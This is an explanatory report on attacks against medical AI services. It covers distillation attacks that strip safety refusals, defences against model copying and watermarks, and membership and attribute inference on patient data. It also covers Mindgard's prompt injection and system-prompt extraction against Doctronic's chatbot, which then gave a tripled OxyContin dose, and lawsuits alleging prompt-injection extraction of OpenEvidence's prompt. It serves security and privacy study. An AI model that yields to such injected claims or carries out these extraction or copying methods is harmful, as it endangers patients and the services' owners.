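A copy of a medical chatbot may not keep the original's refusals. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical LLM. They then fine-tuned a general model, Llama-3 8B, on 25,000 of the answers. The attack cost about $12.

The researchers' measurements don't support their description of the result as a close copy. On BERTScore, the copy's answers were less similar to Meditron's (0.42) than the untouched Llama model's answers were (0.50). Another measure of similarity rose only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35.

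The loss of safety is better supported. A software filter classed 65% of the copy's replies to 5,000 harmful medical requests as unsafe, compared with 49% for Meditron and 48% for the unmodified Llama. The copy's training questions were all harmless, so it had no examples of how to refuse. However, fine-tuning on any harmless answers might have had the same effect, and the study did not control for that. The filter is also questionable. In a smaller test, Meditron gave a real answer to only 14% of harmful requests, yet the filter classed 66% of its replies as unsafe.

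### Altering the answers

A service can alter its answers to try to spoil a copier's training data. Raj and colleagues tested three such defences on a simplified version of the gallbladder model. MAD and GRAD² change the probabilities in ways meant to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers to images that look unlike the model's normal input. The table shows accuracy under each defence for three ways of choosing queries.

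| | No defence | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, queries chosen for uncertainty | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, queries chosen for variety | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

In five of the nine combinations, the copy was more accurate with the defence than without it. Some of those differences amount to only two or three images and could be due to chance. All three defences lowered the original's accuracy, and with MAD, 90 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer.

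A reviewer of the 2024 version argued that these results don't prove the defences useless, since some copies got worse. That is true of Adaptive Misinformation, which made the original get one more image wrong out of 122 and lowered the scores of two of the three copies by 9 and 13 points. But this defence gives misleading answers to images unlike the normal input. In a clinic, such an image may come from a new scanner or a patient with a rare disease, and a misleading answer could harm the patient.

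This approach has a basic problem in medicine when a service returns only the top label, because altering the hidden probabilities then affects a copier only if it changes the label, which is the diagnosis. Shen and colleagues tested no defences, but they similarly point out that reports have to stay truthful.

### Limiting queries and checking users

A cap on queries low enough to stop copying would also stop ordinary customers. Raj and colleagues used 5,000 queries and Shen and colleagues used 1,500. A hospital that sends 50 scans a day would reach 5,000 in 100 days.

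A copier can also spread queries over many accounts. The best evidence comes from general chatbots. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which is legitimate when the owner agrees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The campaigns mainly sought skills such as coding and reasoning, not diagnosis.

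Anthropic responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns and stricter checks on high-risk accounts, including education, research and startup accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網, in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), reports Anthropic's allegation of a later, larger campaign, in which people linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy legitimate user might send. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

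In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers obtain by around 90% to 99%. That is a large improvement for a general chatbot, but copying a narrow diagnostic model takes far less data. A 99% cut to the Alibaba-linked campaign would still leave 288,000 exchanges, more than 50 times what Raj and colleagues used.

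Detection works best when the copier's queries look unusual. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on general language models. Two detectors recognised a copier who generated questions from templates and follow-ups, but could hardly tell a copier's ordinary questions from normal traffic. A copier who sends real ultrasound images would also blend in, while one who sends altered photographs of mushrooms should be easy to catch. Rejecting everything except chest X-rays would block ADA-STEAL as published, but nobody has tested whether a modified version could get past such a filter.

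Checking who the users are probably helps more in medicine than elsewhere. A company that sells to a few hundred hospitals can verify each one and forbid copying in the contract, though a dishonest hospital employee would still have access. Both measures are harder for the maker of a skin-checking app that anyone can download.

### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark is meant to prove copying after it has happened, not to prevent it. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs, much like a harmless backdoor. If a rival's model gives the same unusual answers, it is probably a copy.

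A watermark may not carry over to a copied model, because the copier never sends the secret inputs that would teach the copy the secret answers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested this on four datasets, with 50 secret inputs per model. The copies agreed closely with the originals on ordinary inputs but matched the secret answers no more often than chance. Every watermark check failed, including those on ordinary neural networks.

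Other designs tie the watermark more closely to the model's normal task, so that a copy picks it up too. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) found that a copier can remove earlier versions of such watermarks. With its own design, copies still gave the secret answers at least 70.15% of the time after attempted removal. That is promising, but the test used a removal method that the watermark's designers already knew about.

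Marks hidden in a language model's text are also unreliable evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues found that they often left no detectable trace in the copy. When a mark did leave a trace, translating the answers into French and back before training weakened it, but also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

Even with a perfect watermark, the owner can identify a copy only by testing the suspect model. If a rival sells access to a copy, the owner can pose as a customer and query it. But an attacker can use a copy privately to prepare altered scans without ever giving anyone else access to it.

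## Can information about patients be recovered from a model?

Someone who can query a model, or who has made a copy of it, may also learn about patients. Researchers often use "leak" for three different outcomes. An attacker may infer a hidden fact about a person, such as a genetic variant, work out that a person's record was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce the record. These attacks require different knowledge, and a defence against one may not work against another.

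### From a dose back to a gene

One form of model inversion is inferring a hidden attribute from a model's output. The idea began with research on warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can allow a stroke if it is too low or cause uncontrolled bleeding if it is too high. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so researchers built models that predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height, weight and medical history. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) worked backwards from such a model's output to infer a hidden attribute of the patient.

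An invented example shows the logic. Suppose 40% of patients have a certain genotype, and a dose like this patient's is three times as likely with that genotype as without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patient has it is

(0.40 × 3) / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) ≈ 67%

The dosing model supplies the "three times". The real attack applies the same reasoning to several unknowns at once. The attacker knows the patient's settled dose and some basic data, such as age, race, height and weight. She can query the model, and she has published figures on how common each attribute is and how far the model's predictions usually miss. She then takes four steps:

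1. List every combination of attributes that the patient might have.
2. Run each combination through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each one a weight, which is higher if its attributes are common and its predicted dose is close to the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and pick the genotype with the largest total.

The team built its model on 2,644 patients. The attack identified the VKORC1 variant in up to 58% of them, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the variant was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model was more accurate than guessing.

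### McSherry's objection

Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy (explained below), responded to such attacks in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites the post for the view that statistical inference is just science and not a threat to privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar argument. Once a model has captured a true link between a gene and an outward sign, the link can be applied to anyone, including people who never contributed data. A developer cannot prevent this, because a useful model has to work on new patients.

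The warfarin results largely support the objection. The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points less accurate for patients whose records were not in the training data, so roughly 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing came from a medical pattern that also holds for these patients.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a reply by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, including Fredrikson, accepts this and narrows the claim. It proposes measuring how much better an attacker does on people in the training data than on the general population. For the warfarin model, the difference was about three points, which is small but not a fluke, since a similar gap appeared on average across 100 other ways of splitting the patients.

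A second reply is that a pattern is harmless only if the attacker could have learned it elsewhere. Jayaraman and Evans tested this on Texas hospital records. Their attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic, and the table shows how many picks were correct.

| Similar records the attacker already has | Without the model | With the model's outputs | With its parameters |
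|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with plenty of similar data gained almost nothing from the model, but one with only 50 records doubled her accuracy by reading its parameters. The results were the same whether or not a patient's record had been in the training data.

McSherry's point is therefore right about most of these attacks, but they can still do harm. A hospital's private data can contain a pattern that nobody has published, and a person whose condition an insurer guesses correctly suffers the same harm whether or not their own record was in the data. The objection matters most for choosing a remedy, because patients cannot protect themselves by withholding their records. Protection has to come from limiting who can use the model or what it discloses.

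### Detecting that a patient was in the training data

Membership inference concerns only the training data. A model usually fits the records it trained on more closely than new ones. Suppose a classifier gives the correct diagnosis an average probability of 98% on X-rays from its training set and 85% on similar new ones. A probability of 98% would then suggest that an X-ray was in the training set, but it wouldn't prove it, because some new X-rays are also easy to classify.

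Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models", which imitate the target but whose training records the attacker knows. They then trained another model to distinguish the shadow models' answers about records they were trained on from their answers about other records. On Texas hospital discharge records, this attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Newer attacks allow for the fact that some records are easier than others. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without it, and compares the scores they give it. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a model trained with the record scores it higher than one trained without it is

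θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here θ is the attack's AUC for that record, μ and σ² are the average and variance of the scores in each group, and Φ turns the result into a probability. A θ of 0.5 would mean that the attack does no better than guessing. With invented averages of 3.0 and 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, θ is 0.92.

The attacker normally needs to have the record already, or much of it, so she learns only that it was used. That may be worthless if the model was trained on the general population. It matters more for a model described by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so learning that a person's record was used reveals that they have cancer. *Private and interpretable clinical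 prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack on whole groups, which identifies the patient cohorts used to train a clinical predictor called LORIS. A cohort may come from one small study or one hospital.

### How much medical models leak

In November 2026, Askari and Golnari measured membership leakage on chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They left several public image encoders unchanged and trained 200 small classifiers on top of each encoder, using a random half of 10,500 patients for each classifier. The table shows results for two of the encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder. "Network" means a classifier with one hidden layer, and a pass is one run through the training data.

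| Encoder and classifier | AUC for diagnosis | AUC of the attack | Members found, at 1 false alarm per 1,000 non-members | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, network, 30 passes | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, network, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
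| RAD-DINO, network, 30 passes | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

With RAD-DINO, the extra 25 passes made the model leak far more information without improving its diagnoses. RAD-DINO's developers had already used images from the same collection, so its figures are an upper bound. On a second collection, the attack on the 30-pass network had an AUC of 0.810.

These figures also assume an attacker who can train 199 other models of the same design on the same pool of patients. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, conclude that such attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using them as the measure of privacy leads developers to sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. *SoK* (2024) similarly suggests that current attacks may not pose severe risks to models that read electrocardiograms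 (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

The attack is poor at searching a population but good at confirming a suspicion about one person, because the reliability of a hit depends on how likely the person was to be in the training data in the first place. Suppose an attacker uses it on the leakiest model in the table and tests a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. She correctly flags about 124 of them, but also flags 999 people who weren't, so only 11% of her hits are real. If she instead tests one person who she thinks is as likely as not to be in the data, a hit raises that probability to 99%, although the attack misses a true member seven times out of eight.

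Average results also understate the risk to some patients. With the linear classifier on RAD-DINO, the attack's overall AUC is only 0.694, but for about 150 of the 10,500 patients it is at least 0.9. Knolle and colleagues found that the number of highly exposed patients rises with a model's capacity, and that under-represented groups, defined for instance by disease, race or insurance, are more exposed than others.

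Askari and Golnari trace the risk to unusual records, such as X-rays with many or rare findings or few close matches. Exposure was not higher when an encoder's output reflected a patient's age, sex or race more strongly, and erasing much of this information did not weaken the attack. The two studies are compatible, because patients in a small group may have fewer records similar to theirs.

Exposure varies just as much among language models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one membership attack reached an AUC near 0.9 on small fine-tuned models, while others barely beat guessing on large pretrained ones. A chatbot that a hospital fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own notes is closer to the small fine-tuned models.

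### Patients who come back

A model can retain information about a patient that affects her later care, even if no one attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (September 2026), Knolle's team trained models on patients' older ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency department records, then tested them on later records from the same people. Each patient's older records were in the training data of half the models.

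In a few cases, training on a patient's older records shifted a later prediction for that patient by more than 70 percentage points. Some ECG predictions changed even when the new recording was made more than 25 years after the last one used in training. The predictions shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health, so the models more often missed new diseases. Hospitals cannot easily exclude these patients from AI readings, because removing names from the training data also hides whose records it contains.

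The results depended heavily on the type of model. On the emergency records, the team tested random forests (which combine many decision trees), a neural network and logistic regression (a simple linear method).

| Model | Training records with a changed prediction | Later records with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.5% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.04% |

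Membership inference exploits this kind of change. The small percentages in the last column suggest that an attacker could succeed with a later record of the patient instead of the one used in training, but only rarely.

### When a model reproduces a record

Reproducing a patient's record is the most serious outcome, because the attacker doesn't need to have the record beforehand. A diagnostic classifier is an unlikely source. Shokri and colleagues point out that inverting a classifier yields the features typical of a category, not an actual training record. Aroua and colleagues describe an attack that rebuilt recognisable faces from a face-recognition system, but each category in that system was a single person. A category such as pneumonia covers thousands of patients, so an image typical of the category doesn't show any particular patient.

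Models that generate text are more likely to reveal patient information. Aroua and colleagues describe an attack that generates a large amount of text with a language model, then looks for passages to which that model assigns a much higher probability than a second model does. These passages are probably memorised. Rare sequences are the most likely to be recovered, and in medical notes they often describe people with rare diseases. Federated learning does not remove the risk, since even one update sent by a hospital can reveal much of the text used to compute it.

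Hospitals would like to share scans made by image generators in place of real ones, but this does not protect a patient whose scan the generator has nearly copied. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (Dar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common type of generator memorises scans. Askari and Golnari cite this work and a 2026 audit as showing that rare and distinctive images are most at risk. A copied scan has no name on it, so the danger comes from someone who has another scan of the same patient to match it with.

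Membership tests on generators are easy to misread. One approach measures how accurately the generator reconstructs a scan, since it should do better on scans it trained on. But some scans are easier to reconstruct regardless, and *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing only certain levels of detail. Training scans may also come from different hospitals than the rest, so an attack that appears to detect membership may only be detecting differences between scanners. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which tests a generator called MedVAR with full access to its internals, therefore checks how well metadata or brightness alone would separate the two groups.

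### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record can affect the finished model. Imagine training a model twice, once with Alice's record and once without it. Training involves deliberate randomness, so each run could produce many different models. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every person and every set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without it)

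and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means that the model would have been almost as likely without Alice. Many practical versions also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. To train a neural network this way, developers usually cap each record's influence on the gradient and add random noise.

Differential privacy covers only what a person's own record adds to the results. SoS-VO's *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* gives the example of Alice, whose insurer knows she smokes. A study linking smoking to lung cancer might raise her premiums, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy permits this, and McSherry's argument suggests that it should. When Jayaraman and Evans trained their models with differential privacy at ε = 1, their attack on hidden attributes worked about as well as before.

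Fredrikson and colleagues nevertheless found that a small ε protected genotypes, probably because their noise blurred the link between gene and dose, which both the attacker and the doctor need.

They measured how privacy protection would affect patients by simulating a clinical trial on 853 patients over 90 days. Each patient started on the standard fixed dose, a dose from the ordinary genetic model or a dose from a private version of that model. They used a model of the body's response to predict how fast the blood would clot, then estimated the risks of stroke, bleeding and death from that prediction. The table gives results for private linear models. The second column shows the maximum certainty an attacker could reach that a patient was in the data, starting from 50%.

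| ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty | Attack on VKORC1 | Outcomes compared with the fixed dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | About 5 points better than guessing | Worse |
| 5 | 99.3% | Works better on training patients than on others | Worse |
| 20 | Almost 100% | Within 3 to 5 points of the unprotected model | Fewer strokes and deaths |

At ε of 5 or below, the risk of death or another bad outcome was up to 1.26 times that of the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson told the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery. No real patient was harmed, and the result applies to the privacy methods of 2014 and a small dataset of 2,644 patients. In a dataset that small, each patient noticeably affects the model, so hiding that effect takes a lot of noise.

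In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller and colleagues (2024) later found that even a very large ε could stop attackers from reconstructing training images, with little loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the warfarin study because the attacks have different goals. Rebuilding a scan requires thousands of details about one patient, so slight noise can spoil it, but more noise is needed to hide the single fact of whether a patient was in the training data. A hospital that mainly fears membership inference would therefore need a smaller ε. It could also use a simpler classifier or fewer training passes, which greatly reduced leakage in Askari and Golnari's tests with little or no loss of accuracy, but these measures offer no formal guarantee.

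## Have clinical AI services been attacked outside the laboratory?

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 involve medical AI services that doctors and patients were already using. In one, a security firm manipulated a public chatbot whose maker also runs a system that renews prescriptions in Utah. In the other, a company accused three competitors of trying to find out how its chatbot for doctors works internally. Neither case involved an attempt to harm a patient, which was the danger studied in most of the experiments in earlier sections.

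### The Utah prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah announced that it was letting an AI system renew some prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It is the first such trial that any US state has approved, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup that also employs doctors and runs a telehealth clinic in all 50 states.

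The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes how Doctronic's prescription renewals work. The patient confirms her identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history. The software checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If nothing looks wrong, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

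*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) describes the limits Utah set when it waived some of its rules for a year. The system handles 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After that, the company checks a random 10%.

These reviews are better at catching ordinary mistakes than attacks. Even if a doctor found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, since at that rate 250 renewals would still contain no errors about one time in 20. An attacker could also wait until the full review had ended. The random check would then have a 90% chance of missing a single manipulated renewal and a 59% chance of missing all five if there were five.

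### What the chatbot wrote

Mindgard, a London security firm that grew out of Lancaster University, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January, shortly after the trial began. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* was the first published account, on March 4. Mindgard's researchers gave the chatbot false news about medical regulation, which it accepted as true. It then gave 30 milligrams every 12 hours as the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, triple the usual amount for most adults. It also classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeated a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended.

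The researchers had first got the chatbot to reveal parts of its system prompt. They learned about its safeguards from these parts and found that its medical knowledge ended in June 2024, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. This helped them choose false claims it would accept.

The result fits the experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which fabricated evidence led chatbots to recommend dangerous drugs. The result is weaker evidence in one respect, because the news accounts give examples but no success rate. Readers can't tell whether the attack worked at once or after many failures. However, Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard told Axios that the target was among the easiest he had ever broken.

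The false news was part of the model's input in one conversation, and the model's parameters stayed the same. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, likewise told MedCity News that the test did not change how the system worked for any other user. Axios describes the researchers as altering the chatbot's "baseline knowledge", which could suggest that they had corrupted the model for everyone, but nothing in the reports supports that.

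The manipulation could still reach a doctor, because the chatbot's conversations can feed into medical summaries. Axios warns that a malicious user could influence these summaries, as well as recommendations about refills. This is a more plausible route to harm than the chat window, because a busy doctor may read the summary and skip the conversation. Pavelle responded that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. That review helps only if the physician notices the false information, and the next section looks at how often doctors do.

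### The company's answer

Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot had written these things. Pavelle argued that a chatbot's text cannot issue a prescription. He said that the Utah version gets the patient's list of drugs from her medical records and can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. He said it also checks doses against outside databases and refers anything unusual to a physician. He added that every Doctronic program excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation or a note.

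For the opioid, this is a good answer. If a separate program refuses to issue OxyContin, it doesn't matter what dose the chatbot gives. An earlier section suggested this kind of check as a defence against the worst injected advice. Doctronic's version also limits what the software can do, so nobody has to recognise the attack.

This doesn't address the vaccine claim, because a patient can act on bad advice without a prescription. Doctronic has a second AI system that monitors conversations for danger, but it is unclear from the accounts why it failed to stop the false claims, or whether it was running at the time. Someone who plants a false claim in their own conversation is unlikely to believe it, so the danger is to patients whose conversations somebody else has altered, for instance through a browser extension. Mindgard did not test that kind of attack.

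Mindgard also did not test the Utah version. Pavelle said that version would have rejected the same attempts. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. The claim that the Utah system is safer therefore depends on its developer's description. That description is plausible, and the state's AI office supports it, saying the office knew of such risks beforehand and designed the trial around them.

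Even if every check works as described, a drug can be on the list and at the right dose but no longer suit the patient. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the 190 drugs include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Information about a new ulcer has to come from the records or the patient's answers. If someone altered those answers, the checks on drug and dose would not catch it. But a patient who wants a renewal can also hide an ulcer from a doctor, so this weakness is only partly specific to AI.

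Pavelle also doubted that anyone would bother, since there is no large black market in statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). That reasoning is fair for people seeking drugs to misuse or resell. It applies less to someone who wants to hurt a particular patient, though that person would first have to get past the identity check.

### Mindgard's interest, and its two support tickets

Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so an alarming report about a famous trial is good advertising. The company also chose the target, the examples and the outlet that got the story first. This is a reason to be careful about its broader claims, such as how easy the attack was, but it gives little reason to doubt the outputs, which Doctronic accepted as a known property of language models.

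The handling of Mindgard's report may be more worrying than the flaws it described. Mindgard told Axios that it wrote to Doctronic's support team on January 23 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on January 27 to say that the flaws were still there and that it planned to publish, and the ticket was closed again two days later. If Mindgard's account is accurate, a warning about dangerous medical advice went through ordinary customer support. Pavelle said in a statement to Axios that the company welcomes such reports and continually tests its own systems.

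### The trial after March

Doctors opposed the trial most strongly, and security was only a small part of their objection. In a March letter, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the trial because of side effects and drug interactions. Smith said he and his colleagues had learned of the trial from the news. The five specialists who oversee the trial work on AI, and none is a doctor.

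The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, as of July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every refill order and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Early headlines about prescriptions with no doctor involved were therefore premature. A manipulated conversation would still have had to get past a physician at that point. Utah had also taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The head of the state's AI office thought the system had so far been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial cases to doctors.

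The evidence on how well Doctronic's system works was limited. The company told Nolan that the system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The only publication about its technology, a paper by company scientists that was not independently reviewed, found that its diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Neither figure measures how the system performs when someone tries to mislead it.

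### Three lawsuits over a system prompt

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Investors valued the company at $15 billion in September 2026, and the company says 65% of US physicians use the chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). The chatbot received more than 42 million questions that month.

In 2025 it sued three competitors in federal court, accusing all of them of gaining improper access to the service.

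| Defendant | Filed | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical, a Canadian rival | February 2025 | OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, and moved the allegations to the Doximity case |
| Doximity, a network for US doctors | June 2025 | Settlement in October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Settlement, reported to the court on October 31, 2025 |

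The first suit, OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), is the most detailed. It alleges that Pathway's chief medical officer, who lives in Montreal, registered with a Florida clinician's professional ID number. He then allegedly tried dozens of times to use prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence also alleges that Pathway returned to the service after receiving a demand to stop.

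OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity was similar. It alleged that Doximity executives posed as physicians and spent months trying to extract secrets from the model (Bloomberg Law, *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*). Doximity denied this and countersued, accusing OpenEvidence of spreading misinformation to damage it and lure away its staff (HealthExec, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). Doximity told the court that OpenEvidence was using litigation to stifle fair competition (Manganis, 2025, *Doximity Says AI Startup Using Lawsuits To Thwart Rivals*).

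The alleged false identities would have avoided a limit on questions. Members of the public could ask OpenEvidence only two questions a week, while registered clinicians had unlimited use, according to a 2025 post by the law professor Camilla Hrdy for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. At two questions a week, the 5,000 queries that Raj and colleagues used to copy a gallbladder model would take 48 years. But the ID number is a weak barrier, because the US government publishes these numbers in a register that anyone can search.

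### What a system prompt is worth

In its complaint, OpenEvidence calls the system prompt one of its "crown jewels" and says it represents the model's underlying algorithms. The second description is misleading, because a system prompt is only a set of written instructions and contains nothing the model learned in training. A system prompt might, for example, tell the model to prefer recent guidelines, give doses only with a source, and decline questions that aren't about medicine.

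A rival with the prompt could give the same instructions to another model, but it would still lack OpenEvidence's model, its software for finding relevant papers, and its agreements with journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt would mostly save the rival some of the testing that a developer may need to find instructions that work well.

An attacker can obtain a language model's prompt from a single reply that contains it, whereas imitating the model takes thousands of answers and doesn't reveal its instructions. But unlike someone copying the model, an attacker seeking the prompt has trouble confirming that he has succeeded, because the model can invent convincing instructions and an outsider has no original to compare them with.

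A system prompt may be more useful to an attacker than to a competitor. Mindgard used what it learned from Doctronic's prompt to prepare its next step. A developer can reduce this risk by assuming that the prompt will leak and putting the important limits in separate software, as Doctronic says it has done in Utah. Some companies don't keep their prompts secret, and Pathway's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts.

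### Is asking questions a form of theft?

In June 2025, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes only a single 15-minute chat on a public website, in which the chatbot mostly replied that the questions were outside its scope. According to the memorandum, the executive used his real name and email address, and as a Canadian doctor he had no US number to enter. It adds that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had registered with Pathway as a physician, although he isn't one.

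The two accounts conflict on how much happened and whose ID number it was, and no court decided between them. They agree that OpenEvidence did not claim to know that Pathway had obtained the prompt. OpenEvidence described attempts and inferred that they had succeeded. Pathway argued that the trade-secret claim therefore failed, because US law forbids acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means but does not mention attempts.

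A broader defence would apply even to someone who succeeded. US law allows reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it was made. Two lawyers writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025) explain that taking a machine apart is legal, but breaking in to steal the blueprints is not. They cite a 2012 ruling by a California court that breaking a product's terms of service does not make reverse engineering an improper means of obtaining a trade secret. Hrdy notes that courts in some other trade-secret cases have ruled the opposite.

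OpenEvidence argued that testing a rival's chatbot with ordinary questions is like tasting its soda, while prompt injection is like sneaking into the factory for the recipe. Neither comparison fits well. Someone who sneaks into a factory goes where the owner has not let him in, but a person who questions a chatbot uses only the interface the company has opened to him, and the company's own software outputs the text. But a soda bottle can't be talked into giving away its recipe, and a customer who lies about who he is has done more than taste the product.

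The law also requires the owner of a secret to take reasonable measures to protect it. OpenEvidence said that it restricted access and built in safeguards. The lawyers at Law Bulletin Media ask what "reasonable" means when the developer cannot explain why its model revealed something. Such safeguards have been unreliable in the tests described in earlier sections, so if a court required a model that never leaks, no system prompt would be protected.

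Pathway raised a related point about the digital copyright law, under which OpenEvidence had also sued. That law forbids breaking through technical locks and was written for passwords and encryption. According to Pathway, the US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that hostile prompts don't count as breaking a lock, because technically they are the same as any other prompt. This similarity makes prompt injection hard to fit into the law and hard for software to block.

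### What the court decided

Hrdy expected the trade-secret claim to look very strong at first, but OpenEvidence never got a ruling on it. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity, Pathway's new owner, so it withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Six days later it filed a new version of the Doximity complaint that included Pathway but not the trade-secret claim, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Doximity's annual report.

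OpenEvidence's remaining claims, mostly about access, were computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to property. To win on contract, for example, it would have to show that the defendants had agreed to its terms, broken them and caused harm, but not that the system prompt was a secret.

On January 22, 2026, the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed, along with Doximity's own claims against OpenEvidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not find that anyone had committed computer fraud. It suggests that a company can get such a case past this stage even when the alleged attack consisted of typing questions into a chatbot.

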